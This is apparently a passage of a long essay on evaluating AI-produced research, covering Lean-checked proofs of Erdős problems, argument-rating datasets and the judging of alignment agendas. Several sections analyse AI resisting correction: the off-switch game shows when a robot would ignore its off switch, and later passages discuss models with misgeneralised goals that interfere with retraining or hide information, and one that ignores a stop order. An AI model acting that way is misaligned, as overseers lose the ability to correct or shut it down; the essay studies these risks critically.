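Models have improved a lot since then. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that the two newest models tested resolved 43–44% of a random sample of open conjectures about integer sequences, with Lean checking the proofs. But their mistakes are no easier to see in prose. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), one mathematician's account of working with an AI system, describes its typical failure as "fluent, plausible, incorrect output". Because of a rounding fault, one search program found no solutions, and its output was the same as if none existed. The worst setbacks came when the mathematician put off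 a check and built on a result that turned out to be wrong. It helped to ask which independently known quantity a result had been compared with, and what the output would look like if the result were wrong.

AI systems can also find mistakes in human proofs. Kulkarni's research agent found a flaw in a published proof that a certain algorithm protects people's private data by constructing a counterexample with three items. A small counterexample is ideal output from an AI because the reader can work through it without having to trust the system that found it. Kulkarni adds that an expert still needs to audit the agent's own proofs, which are in ordinary prose.

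Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects more than a thousand mathematical problems left behind by Paul Erdős. Bloom marks a problem as open when he knows of no solution, but the literature is scattered, and some of these problems have already been solved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved.

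In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) had Google's AI attempt 700 of the Erdős problems marked open. An AI filter discarded most of the output, and experts graded 200 of the remaining candidate solutions. They judged 137 fundamentally wrong. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13, or 6.5% of the 200, answered the question Erdős had meant. The remaining 50 were valid proofs of an easier reading of the problem, so a checker that looked only at the steps would have passed them too.

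Of the 13, five seemed to be original solutions and the other eight already had solutions in the literature, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) later put the number solved autonomously at four. Dividing 13 by 700 doesn't give a success rate, because the 13 include previously published solutions and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

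Formalising the problems beforehand doesn't remove the ambiguity. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe an earlier project in which an AI agent resolved nine formal statements from the Erdős collection. The nine came from seven problems, and only four of those problems were unambiguously settled. One problem concerned the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several precise meanings. The agent disproved the claim under one meaning and proved it under another, and the claim remains open under a third. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes that problem as the first that an AI system solved autonomously with no earlier solution known. The problem was so vaguely worded on the collection's website that nobody was sure what Erdős had intended.

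Adamczewski and Bloom wanted a test without these weaknesses. Bloom picked 68 conjectures whose solutions would merit a paper in a good journal. Most already had a formal statement, and he personally reviewed every one that an AI had translated. A submission counted only if it proved exactly the agreed statement and used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Of five models, only GPT-6 Astra solved any within the standard budget of $300 per problem. It solved two, and three more in further attempts with larger budgets and other settings. Its other 66 attempts in the standard test used up the budget without producing an accepted proof.

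When Lean checks a proof of a vetted statement, a failed attempt doesn't produce a result that readers might wrongly believe. The rest of conceptual research lacks this protection, since a failed attempt there usually produces a paper. The protection depended on Bloom knowing what the problems meant. Expert referees also know earlier work in the field, so they can spot missing citations that a proof checker would not detect. In the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians referee AI proofs of unpublished results, all three referees of one submission asked for revisions because it failed to cite similar arguments in earlier work (*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) prints the decision).

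### The off-switch game

Alignment theorems also raise the fourth question, whether the assumptions hold. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot wants what is best for the human and is considering an action worth U to them, but only the human knows U. The robot can act immediately, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also defer, meaning it proposes the action and lets the human decide. A faultless human allows the action if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off.

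Suppose that, as far as the robot knows, U is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 2. Acting is worth the average of that range, 0.5. If the robot defers, the human turns every negative outcome into 0, so deferring is worth

(1/3) ∫₀² u du = 2/3.

In this example, the robot does better by deferring. More generally, it never does worse by deferring to a faultless human, whatever it believes about U, because replacing the negative values of U with 0 can't lower the average. The proof is short, and a computer could check it.

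Now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whatever U is. A human who was always wrong would allow only the harmful actions, which would be worth −1/6 on average. Deferring is therefore worth

(1 − e) × 2/3 + e × (−1/6) = 2/3 − 5e/6.

At e = 0.1, deferring is worth about 0.58, so the robot should still defer. At e = 0.2, deferring is worth 0.5, the same as acting. At e = 0.3, it is worth about 0.42, so a robot that aims to do what is best for the human should ignore the off switch. A Lean proof of the formula would be valid in all three cases.

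The kind of error matters too, and the overall error rate doesn't show which kind the human makes. If the human sometimes allows harmful actions but never blocks good ones, deferring is always worth at least 0.5, because even a human who approved everything would do no worse than a robot that acts at once. If the human never allows harmful actions but blocks good ones with probability q, deferring is worth (1 − q) × 2/3, which drops below 0.5 once q exceeds 1/4. So in this model, only unnecessary vetoes can give the robot a reason to resist.

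The proof also relies on a premise about the robot's beliefs. If the robot thinks U lies between 1 and 2, it is certain that the action is good. Acting is then worth 1.5 and deferring is worth 1.5 × (1 − e), where e is the chance of human error, so the robot acts if e is above zero. It would still act even if its certainty were mistaken and the action were disastrous.

An AI-written paper might announce a machine-checked proof that robots uncertain about human wishes will accept being switched off. Even if every step were valid and the definitions were sensible, the paper's claim would be wrong for a robot whose overseers are mistaken 30% of the time, because the theorem assumes overseers who are never mistaken. Researchers can measure how often people err on proposals whose results are already known. But they need the error rate for proposals from a more capable system, which people will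 probably find harder to judge, and they can only estimate that rate by informal argument.

### Could formal methods cover more of alignment?

Someone might object that this describes formal methods as they used to be, when translating a proof was so laborious that few people tried. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, as Hales notes, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) puts the fall in cost at four orders of magnitude and also suggests formal proofs for security policies and financial contracts. If formalising an argument costs almost nothing, AI systems could perhaps formalise most alignment research, including its assumptions.

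The objection is right about existing theorems. Formalising results like those of Garrabrant and colleagues would remove doubts about the steps and expose hidden assumptions. Proving the off-switch theorem in Lean, for example, requires writing down how the human decides, so a reader who wonders whether the theorem applies to a real robot at least gets a complete list of conditions to examine.

It is also right about much of the software around an AI system. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to the Lean project's website, engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar and then test whether the model and the production code give the same answers. A company could do something similar for the permissions that confine an AI agent to certain files. This works because the rules determine whether a request should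 succeed, which gives engineers an exact standard for the code.

A trained neural network is a mathematical object too, and people can prove theorems about its outputs, but it can be hard to state the theorem they want. To prove that a model will not deceive its operators, somebody would first have to formally define deception, the operators and the situations the model might meet. These definitions could easily run to thousands of lines, as those for finite simple groups did, and no community of experts has spent decades agreeing on them. An AI could write candidate definitions in an afternoon, but people would then have to decide whether "deception" in the code covers, say, a true but misleading answer, which is the kind of conceptual question formalisation was supposed to settle.

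In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but worry that calls to do it as fast as possible could do lasting damage. Mathematicians can at least compare a definition with textbooks. If AI agents built a library of alignment definitions and the definition of honesty was bad, every later theorem about honest systems would inherit the mistake, and Lean would still accept the proofs.

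Easier formalisation should still change what reviewers ask for. When an AI system submits a theorem about safety, reviewers can reasonably expect the Lean proof, a statement short enough to read, an example that satisfies the theorem's conditions and a list of every assumption about the real world. For the off-switch game, the list would include the human's error rate, which somebody would still have to find out.

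## Checking an informal argument

Most conceptual alignment research consists of arguments in ordinary prose, which no proof checker can read. A reader can still work through such an argument in a fixed order:

1. Write out the premises and the conclusion as separate sentences, and add any premise the author left unstated.
2. Fix the meaning of each key term, and check that it stays the same throughout.
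3. Find the premise that carries the weight. It is often the one the author says least about.
4. Look for a counterexample, meaning a case in which the stated premises are true and the conclusion is false.
5. Compare the argument with the best objections other people have already raised.
6. Only then rate the whole.

The rating comes last because a reader who has already reached a verdict will find it hard to look seriously for a counterexample. Counterexamples to informal arguments are also less conclusive than those in mathematics. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), five people, most of them philosophers, judged 60 counterexamples to definitions. Agreement between pairs of raters was only 0.10 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Writing down why each premise holds in the counterexample therefore helps others see where they disagree.

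### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

People can judge arguments about utilitarianism (roughly, the view that the right action is the one that does the most good overall) even though nobody can look up whether it is true. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) built the collection in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* on this idea. They point out that few of the big debates in philosophy have ended, although both sides often agree on which arguments are important.

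Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism. Bob could object that people's moral reactions depend on more than consequences, or that the theory struggles when the amounts of good are infinite. A utilitarian and an opponent can agree that the first objection is more central and the second is harder to dispute. If they can see from Alice's text that she only means finite cases, they can also agree that the second objection hardly matters. Cooper and colleagues argue that arguments are easier to rate when they are presented alongside the claims and objections they respond to.

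The dataset therefore pairs short texts that take a position with critiques of them, on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. The September 2025 draft covers 951 critiques, about half of them written by AI models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

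Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions, including centrality and strength. Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Suppose an author gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, each 50% likely to hold and each enough alone. The conclusion is then 75% likely. Without one of the reasons it is 50% likely, a third less, so a critique of that reason has a centrality of about 1/3. Strength is how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks. Centrality times strength gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes.

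Raters often split that product into its factors differently. Suppose a critic shows that a voting system lacks some property and calls the property vital when it is trivial. One rater may consider this a failed attack on the central claim that the system is good, while another may consider it a successful attack on the minor claim that the system has the property. Both arrive at a low product, so the researchers compare only the product.

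The other dimensions are simpler. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true. Clarity is whether a reader who makes an effort can work out what the critique means. Dead weight is the share that contributes nothing, such as a complaint, made without giving an example, that the author ignores the complexities of the issue. The single-issue score records whether the critique sticks to one objection. For the overall score, raters start from centrality times strength and adjust for insight, clarity and errors.

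A critique can be correct and still worthless if it doesn't contradict what the author claimed. In the rubric's example, an author argues that an AI agent with perfect memory is potentially very dangerous. A critic replies that perfect memory doesn't necessarily make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless agent that remembers a great deal. The reply is true, but it has very low centrality because the author only said "potentially".

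Raters assign no strength to appeals to authority or to general complaints that the author hasn't justified the claims. They assign little to a point that anyone who held the position would obviously have considered already. When a position is ambiguous, they give most weight to the plausible reading against which the critique is weakest. These rules would also suit people who review AI-written papers, because a model can produce stock objections to anything.

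Raters do not see who wrote a critique. Rating a critique takes 5 to 15 minutes on average when both it and the position are short. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 240 hours to rate all 1,461 critiques once.

### A critique that sounds right and fails

One position in the dataset is a supposed counterexample to Hume's law, the principle that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be from claims about what is. It runs roughly as follows:

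1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, which both look like plain statements of fact. Two critiques of this argument begin in almost the same words, with the claim that it is valid but does not get from "is" to "ought". According to one critique, the hidden "ought" is in premise 1, and according to the other, it is in premise 2. Three experts rated both critiques, and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 rated the critique of premise 1.

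| Dimension | Critique of premise 1, experts | Critique of premise 1, Opus 4 | Critique of premise 2, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1 |

Opus 4 and the experts agreed that the critique of premise 1 was clear, focused and aimed at a central point. They disagreed only about whether it was correct, which can't be judged from how fluently it is written.

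The critique fails because premise 1 is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes. It can be true even if Bertie has no duty to marry anyone, just as "Tom believes the Moon is made of cheese" can be true whatever the Moon is made of. If reporting a moral opinion were enough to make a sentence moral, a pollster who reported that 60% of people think eating meat is wrong would be making a moral claim.

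The mistake is easy to make because people often state Hume's law in terms of words. In Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought*, for example, the law forbids drawing moral conclusions from premises that contain no moral words. Only premise 1 contains the word "ought". The philosopher Toomas Karmo offered a better test, which the essay *in defense of the gap* explains. By this test, a sentence is normative if its truth depends on which moral standards are correct. Suppose that, on the correct standards, Bertie has no duty to marry Madeline. Aunt Dahlia still believes he does, so premise 1 remains true, but her belief is now false, which makes premise 2 false. Premise 2 is therefore normative, although it contains no moral words.

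Opus 4 nearly saw this. It noted in its reasoning that premise 1 describes a belief, but then concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues consider it fairly typical for a model to reach a wrong conclusion in this way, without much thought. A reader who followed the procedure would have stopped at the second step, because "contains an ought" can mean that a sentence mentions a moral claim or that it makes one.

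### How far experts agree

To measure agreement, Cooper and colleagues set aside 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing one another's scores. The raters then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements in two meetings. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not because others disagreed.

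The researchers compared each rater's scores from before and after the discussion with the group's average after it. They measured the gap on the 0-to-1 scale, giving half the weight to the overall score. The raters' average gaps ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. Some of this narrowing was inevitable, because the group's average was calculated from the final scores. People in a meeting may also drift towards the view of whoever argues best, whatever their instructions.

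Emery Cooper also rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and her average gap fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She had AI models' judgements to compare them with, but the researchers' impression was that most of the benefit came from checking again. A lone reviewer can do the same by rating an argument, leaving it, and returning to it later.

Across the wider dataset, the other three main raters, without any discussion, differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 to 0.159 on average, while the best model at the time differed by a little over 0.2.

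Most large disagreements between raters came from different readings of the text, or from different views of how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Discussion usually resolved these, and in nearly all cases the raters ended up within 0.3 of each other. In one case, they largely agreed on how strong a critique was even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. The researchers hoped for this kind of agreement, but a single case can't show how often it happens.

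Three disagreements stayed large. One was about interpretation, and another was about a critique of the claim that poverty does not make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critic compared a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to call only one of them unfree. Overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, because some raters found the comparison more compelling than others did.

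The third disagreement was about a proposal that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Raters disagreed about whether anyone who proposes forced relocation must already have considered this objection and decided to support relocation anyway.

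Both cases have parallels in alignment. Many arguments about future AI depend on imagined scenarios that some readers find compelling and others don't. A company that proposes to train a more powerful system has usually already heard that this is dangerous, so a reviewer has to decide whether repeating the objection adds anything.

The researchers use the agreement between experts to estimate how well an ideal judge could do. Epoch AI reports that they put this ceiling at a correlation of about 0.85 with the experts' average overall ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The square of 0.85 is about 0.72, so more than a quarter of the variation in the ratings would be noise that no judge could predict. The ceiling only measures agreement with these experts, so a judge that avoided an error they all share would score lower.

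Researchers need problems with known answers to test whether agreement goes with accuracy. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*, Marcoci, Webb and colleagues (2023) had teams solve such problems and write down their reasoning. Six experts in logic or the psychology of reasoning then compared pairs of explanations and chose the better-reasoned one in each. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 81% of the time. When one answer was more accurate than the other, the experts preferred its explanation 74% of the time. Judging the reasoning therefore helped them identify the more accurate answer, but less reliably than their agreement might suggest.

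They did much worse on a probability problem that few teams got right. It involves two groups of 100 people. Twenty people in group A and sixty in group B have a flying licence. Somebody drawn at random from all 200 has no licence, and the question is how likely this person is to belong to group A. One team counted the people without licences, 80 in A and 40 in B, and correctly answered 80/120, or 67%. Another wrote out Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and calculated

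(0.2 × 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.25.

The arithmetic is right, but 25% is the answer for someone who has a licence. On this problem, experts preferred the explanation with the more accurate answer only 44% of the time, slightly worse than chance. This is one of nine problems, but it may resemble conceptual alignment research more than the others do, because there too most of the proposed answers may be wrong, and a formula can make an answer to the wrong question look rigorous.

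Cooper's dataset has no such outside check. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so agreeing with the dataset largely means agreeing with her. The six raters in the test had all built the dataset or helped with it, and they settled differences through discussion, so they may share blind spots. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

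The blinding is also weaker than it sounds, because raters can often tell that an AI wrote a critique. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong, so style alone could lead a rater to expect a weak or strong critique. Style may also make weak model-written critiques seem better than they are. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that an untrained judge model scored 29% of very weak model-written critiques at 0.9 or higher, but only 10% of equally weak human-written ones. However, the researchers had chosen some of the model-written critiques because other judge models overrated them.

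Even perfect ratings of individual critiques would not be enough to judge a position, because a reader also has to work out how the critiques overlap. Suppose two critiques would each halve a reader's confidence in the position on their own. Together, they leave a quarter of the original confidence if they are independent, but half if they make the same point in different words.

### An example from alignment

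Consider an invented argument of a kind that an AI system might write: "A model trained on human approval will accept correction, because people approve of models that accept correction." Written out in full, it has three premises:

1. During training, people give higher ratings to answers in which the model accepts correction.
2. Training makes the model behave in ways that earn high ratings.
3. The model will keep behaving in those ways after training, including when people try to correct it over something important.
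4. Therefore, the model will accept correction after training.

The original sentence leaves out premise 3. A reader may not notice, because "people approve" can refer either to the ratings people gave during training, which shaped the model, or to what people would think of its later conduct, which doesn't by itself affect the model. People would disapprove if the model later refused correction, but their disapproval could change the model only if they were able to retrain it. Whether the model would let them is what the argument was meant to establish.

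The meaning of "accept correction" also shifts. In a rated conversation, it usually means admitting a mistake when the user points one out. A safety researcher wants to know whether developers will be able to stop, retrain or replace the model. A model could be very good at admitting mistakes to users without anyone having tested whether developers could do this.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Researchers can check premise 1 by reading the ratings and premise 2 by measuring the model's behaviour during training, but premise 3 is about situations that training did not include.

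A counterexample does not have to involve a hostile model. Suppose people trained the model only in conversations, and a company then uses it to run a long software job. An engineer leaves an order to stop in a file the model reads as it works, but the model treats the order as ordinary text and carries on. Premises 1 and 2 are true, since the raters approved of accepting correction and training made the model behave as they liked, but the conclusion is false.

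A more worrying case is a goal that matches the intended one only during training, as in the argument by Hubinger and colleagues. For example, training might produce a model that aims at high ratings and so accepts correction while people are rating it. If its developers then want to retrain it to care less about ratings, the retraining would be a loss by the standard of its current goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the general point that agents can have an incentive to interfere with attempts to change their goals, or to hide information that would prompt such attempts.

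The best-known defence of a similar idea is Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017). The title refers to a system's readiness to let people correct it. Christiano describes an agent that considers, before each action, how happy its overseer would be with that action. The overseer would object if the agent ignored the off button, so the agent turns itself off. He argues that this objection is easy to predict, and that more capable agents will predict it better. His version relies on approval of the action the agent is about to take, so there is no gap between past ratings and present conduct.

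But Christiano assumes an agent that already acts on its overseer's preferences, and the invented argument was supposed to show that training produces such an agent. He also says his discussion mostly applies to situations like those in training. Elsewhere he puts his hopes in adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a system fail and train it on those. He also discusses Yudkowsky's objection that a system may seem corrigible while it is less capable than people and then behave in extreme ways once it is more capable. Christiano rejects Yudkowsky's picture of how such a system would reason but grants that corrigibility learned in training may not hold reliably.

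The invented argument therefore does not establish its conclusion. It does support the weaker claim that the model will probably accept corrections similar to those its raters saw.

The rubric also helps separate good reviews of this argument from bad ones. A reviewer might object that human approval is subjective and varies between cultures. This objection is true and clear, but its centrality is close to 0 because the argument only needs the raters to approve of accepting correction. A reviewer who wrote that premise 3 lacks justification would have picked the right premise, but would deserve little credit without a reason to doubt it, such as the case of the order left in a file. The argument's author could answer this objection by testing the model on corrections less and less like those in training, but would still have to argue that the results carry over to corrections nobody can safely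 test.

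## Judging a research agenda before it has been carried out

Unlike a finished argument, a research agenda consists mostly of work that nobody has done yet. Its author names a problem, proposes a line of work and predicts that the results will matter. A reader can check the reasoning, but the prediction depends on future experiments and often on systems that don't exist yet. Two careful readers can therefore accept the reasoning and still disagree about whether to fund the agenda.

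Suppose an agenda succeeds only if the researchers get a result, the result carries over to more capable systems, and the problem it solves turns out to be important. One reader puts the chances of these at 50%, 30% and 40%, each conditional on the earlier ones holding, which makes 6% overall. A second reader puts them at 70%, 60% and 80%, which makes about 34%. Their estimates differ by at most 40 points on any one condition, but the second reader thinks the agenda is more than five times as likely to succeed.

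Bowkis and colleagues count "steering a body of research" among the hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, because it means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the directions together are broad enough. They note that researchers across whole fields have spent huge effort on unproductive hypotheses. Carlsmith points out that alignment is also a young field with few examples of the work its researchers are looking for, so they have little past experience to guide them.

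### What researchers think of existing agendas

Yudkowsky and Christiano's long dispute was partly about which approach to take, and surveys suggest that the wider field hasn't settled the question either. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment, or that current agendas covered the plausible approaches well. Their agreement on these points doesn't help a funder choose between the agendas.

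O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to rank areas of safety research because they saw uncertainty about which directions to pursue as one of the field's bottlenecks. They asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105. The experts scored importance from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed that solving an area's core problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm. They scored tractability by whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers then multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability.

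The top area, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, scored 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25 out of 25. But the 5.00, its average rating for importance, came from only three people. If a fourth had given it a 2, the average would have dropped to 4.25 and the product to about 18.1, which would have put the area outside the top five. O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional, and they list areas on which the experts disagreed significantly.

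Eliciting latent knowledge, the agenda that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2021, was one of eight areas that survey respondents considered very important but not tractable on a two-year budget. Two years is a short time for theoretical work, so the tractability question favoured areas such as evaluating and monitoring current models. When rating importance, respondents were told to assume that the work would succeed, but whether it will succeed is often what people most disagree about.

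### Rating ideas before and after the work

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), researchers at Stanford, tested how well experts can judge proposals, including ones written by AI. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, 49 experts on language technology each proposed one new way of prompting a language model, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. All the proposals used the same template, and a model rewrote them in one style to hide who had written them. Then 79 experts rated the ideas from 1 to 10.

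Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 against 4.84), but the overall scores (4.85 for AI, 4.68 for human) were too close to tell apart. Overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). The human ideas were probably not the experts' best, since most experts had thought of theirs on the spot and on average ranked it at about the top 43% of their past ideas.

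The reviewers also agreed very little with each other. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two halves and used one half's scores to pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas. The other half sorted these ideas the same way 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure gives 66% and 72% for finished papers at two large machine-learning conferences.

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent an average of about 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

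| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the ideas were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure. It is less certain that the human ideas ended up better. They scored significantly higher on everything except novelty if each review counts separately, but if each idea counts once, the differences could be due to chance.

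Some of the fall was probably due to luck. In the first study, reviewers gave AI ideas an average of about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 ideas that researchers carried out happened to average 6.0. Somewhat lower scores were therefore likely the second time, but that half-point difference is too small to explain a fall of 1.9.

For somebody choosing between proposals, the averages matter less than whether the better-rated proposals became the better projects, and they mostly didn't. The correlation between overall scores before and after the projects were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the proposals rated more exciting tended, if anything, to become less exciting projects. These are rough estimates from small groups, but they give little reason to trust ratings of either AI or human proposals.

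Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the paper would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished papers complained about weak results, missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that does not exist. Six others included studies with human raters, which the people running the experiments replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without those six and got the same result.

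All of these were short projects on prompting, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) instead compares AI-written economics research with human work, and finds a gap of 2.23 standard deviations in the quality of the ideas and 0.90 in their execution. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) checks AI systems' ideas against the choices behind human papers. Even when only the best idea for each paper was counted, the systems fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the research problem but only 12% of those about the method. A different method may be just as good, so this measures similarity more than quality. Neither comparison shows whether experts have become better at picking good proposals.

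Conceptual agendas are probably harder to rate than these projects. Reviewers in the second Stanford study could use experimental results to correct their first impressions, while carrying out a conceptual agenda may mainly produce more arguments.

### Ideas that researchers can simply run

Ratings matter less when an idea is quick to try. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues compared AI and human ideas by testing them, as part of their work on ten benchmarked alignment failures. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying each on a small model for about half an hour, seeing the scores and trying again. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were excluded.

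For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

The humans submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 methods, so luck raised it somewhat. But the leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the methods the agents find.

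In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), when agents worked on a single benchmark, their gains did not carry over to others. The paper adds that agents have nothing to improve when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to judgement, the choice of which experiment to run next. Models were given eight AI research tasks, each with a score to improve. They only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Twenty-four human experts did the same job under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each task served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, meaning roughly that it needed 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert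 23. The uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be small.

The experiments were competent but not original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and none of these, and none of the human submissions, contained a component new to the literature.

The models also attempted four of the tasks without the scoring method. Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times, and an older model fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, these drops could be due to chance, and the experts never attempted this harder version. Both models built their own tests in response, but the older model's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

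Jaffe and Sherburn count picking problems worth solving as part of research taste, but they did not measure it. In both studies, people had already chosen the problem and a metric for progress on it. Researchers proposing an agenda on eliciting latent knowledge would first have to decide what counts as a model reporting what it knows. They could build a benchmark and set agents to work on it, but somebody would still have to judge whether a high score meant the problem was solved.

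Aviation engineers made this kind of mistake in the 1980s and 1990s. They tested autopilots thoroughly against their specifications, yet some aircraft flew into the ground while the autopilot was working as specified. The specifications had not allowed for pilots misunderstanding which mode the autopilot was in.

### Five questions for an agenda

Since overall impressions of a proposal predict so little, reviewers can ask for answers to specific questions instead:

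1. Which difficulty does the agenda remove?
2. Does it really remove that difficulty, or only move it somewhere else?
3. What early result would end the work?
4. What is new in it?
5. What does it cost to find out?

George Heilmeier asked similar questions about proposals when he ran the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s. The five questions are more useful for spotting a weak agenda than for identifying a great one, because a proposal can have good answers to all of them and still fail.

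Suppose an AI system submits the agenda "train a second model to report the first model's goals". The second model, the reporter, would take as input the numbers that the first model, the assistant, computes internally as it works, and would output a description of the assistant's goals. Researchers would train the reporter on small models in which they had planted known goals, then use it on the assistant, a large model whose goals nobody knows.

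The agenda addresses a real difficulty. When an assistant is trained on human approval, its own account of its goals is weak evidence of what they are. The reporter gets no reward for making the assistant look good, and it doesn't have to rely on what the assistant says.

But developers now have to know whether the reporter is honest. If the small models behave as their planted goals would suggest, the reporter can get a perfect score in training either by naming the goal it finds in a model's internal activity or by naming the goal a person would guess from the model's behaviour. The two answers differ only when people would guess wrong, which is when developers most need the reporter. Christiano and colleagues described this problem in their 2021 agenda. Adding a third model to check the reporter would raise the same question about the third model.

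Moving a difficulty can still be progress. Encryption replaces the problem of keeping a long message secret with the much easier problem of keeping a short key secret. For this agenda, its proponents would have to show that honesty is easier to establish in the reporter than in the assistant. It helps that the reporter has one narrow job and that researchers can test it on as many planted goals as they like. But none of those tests involves an assistant as capable as the one that matters, or a goal that arose without being planted.

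Researchers who plan to train a reporter to identify a model's goals from its internal activity could first test it on models whose behaviour doesn't reveal the goals planted in them. They might build 40 models that act alike in ordinary conversation, ten for each of four hidden goals. Random guessing would be right about ten times, so the team should stop if the trained reporter did no better. They should also test a reporter that sees only the conversations. If both reporters got 30 right, the models' behaviour must have revealed the goals after all, and reading the internal activity would have added nothing.

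The team should write down these conditions before they start. Proposals in the first Stanford study had to include a fallback plan. That makes sense for a short project, but an agenda with a fallback for every failure never has to end. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often predicted results and listed reasons to abandon an experiment. It also became about 1.4 times as efficient, though that could be due to chance.

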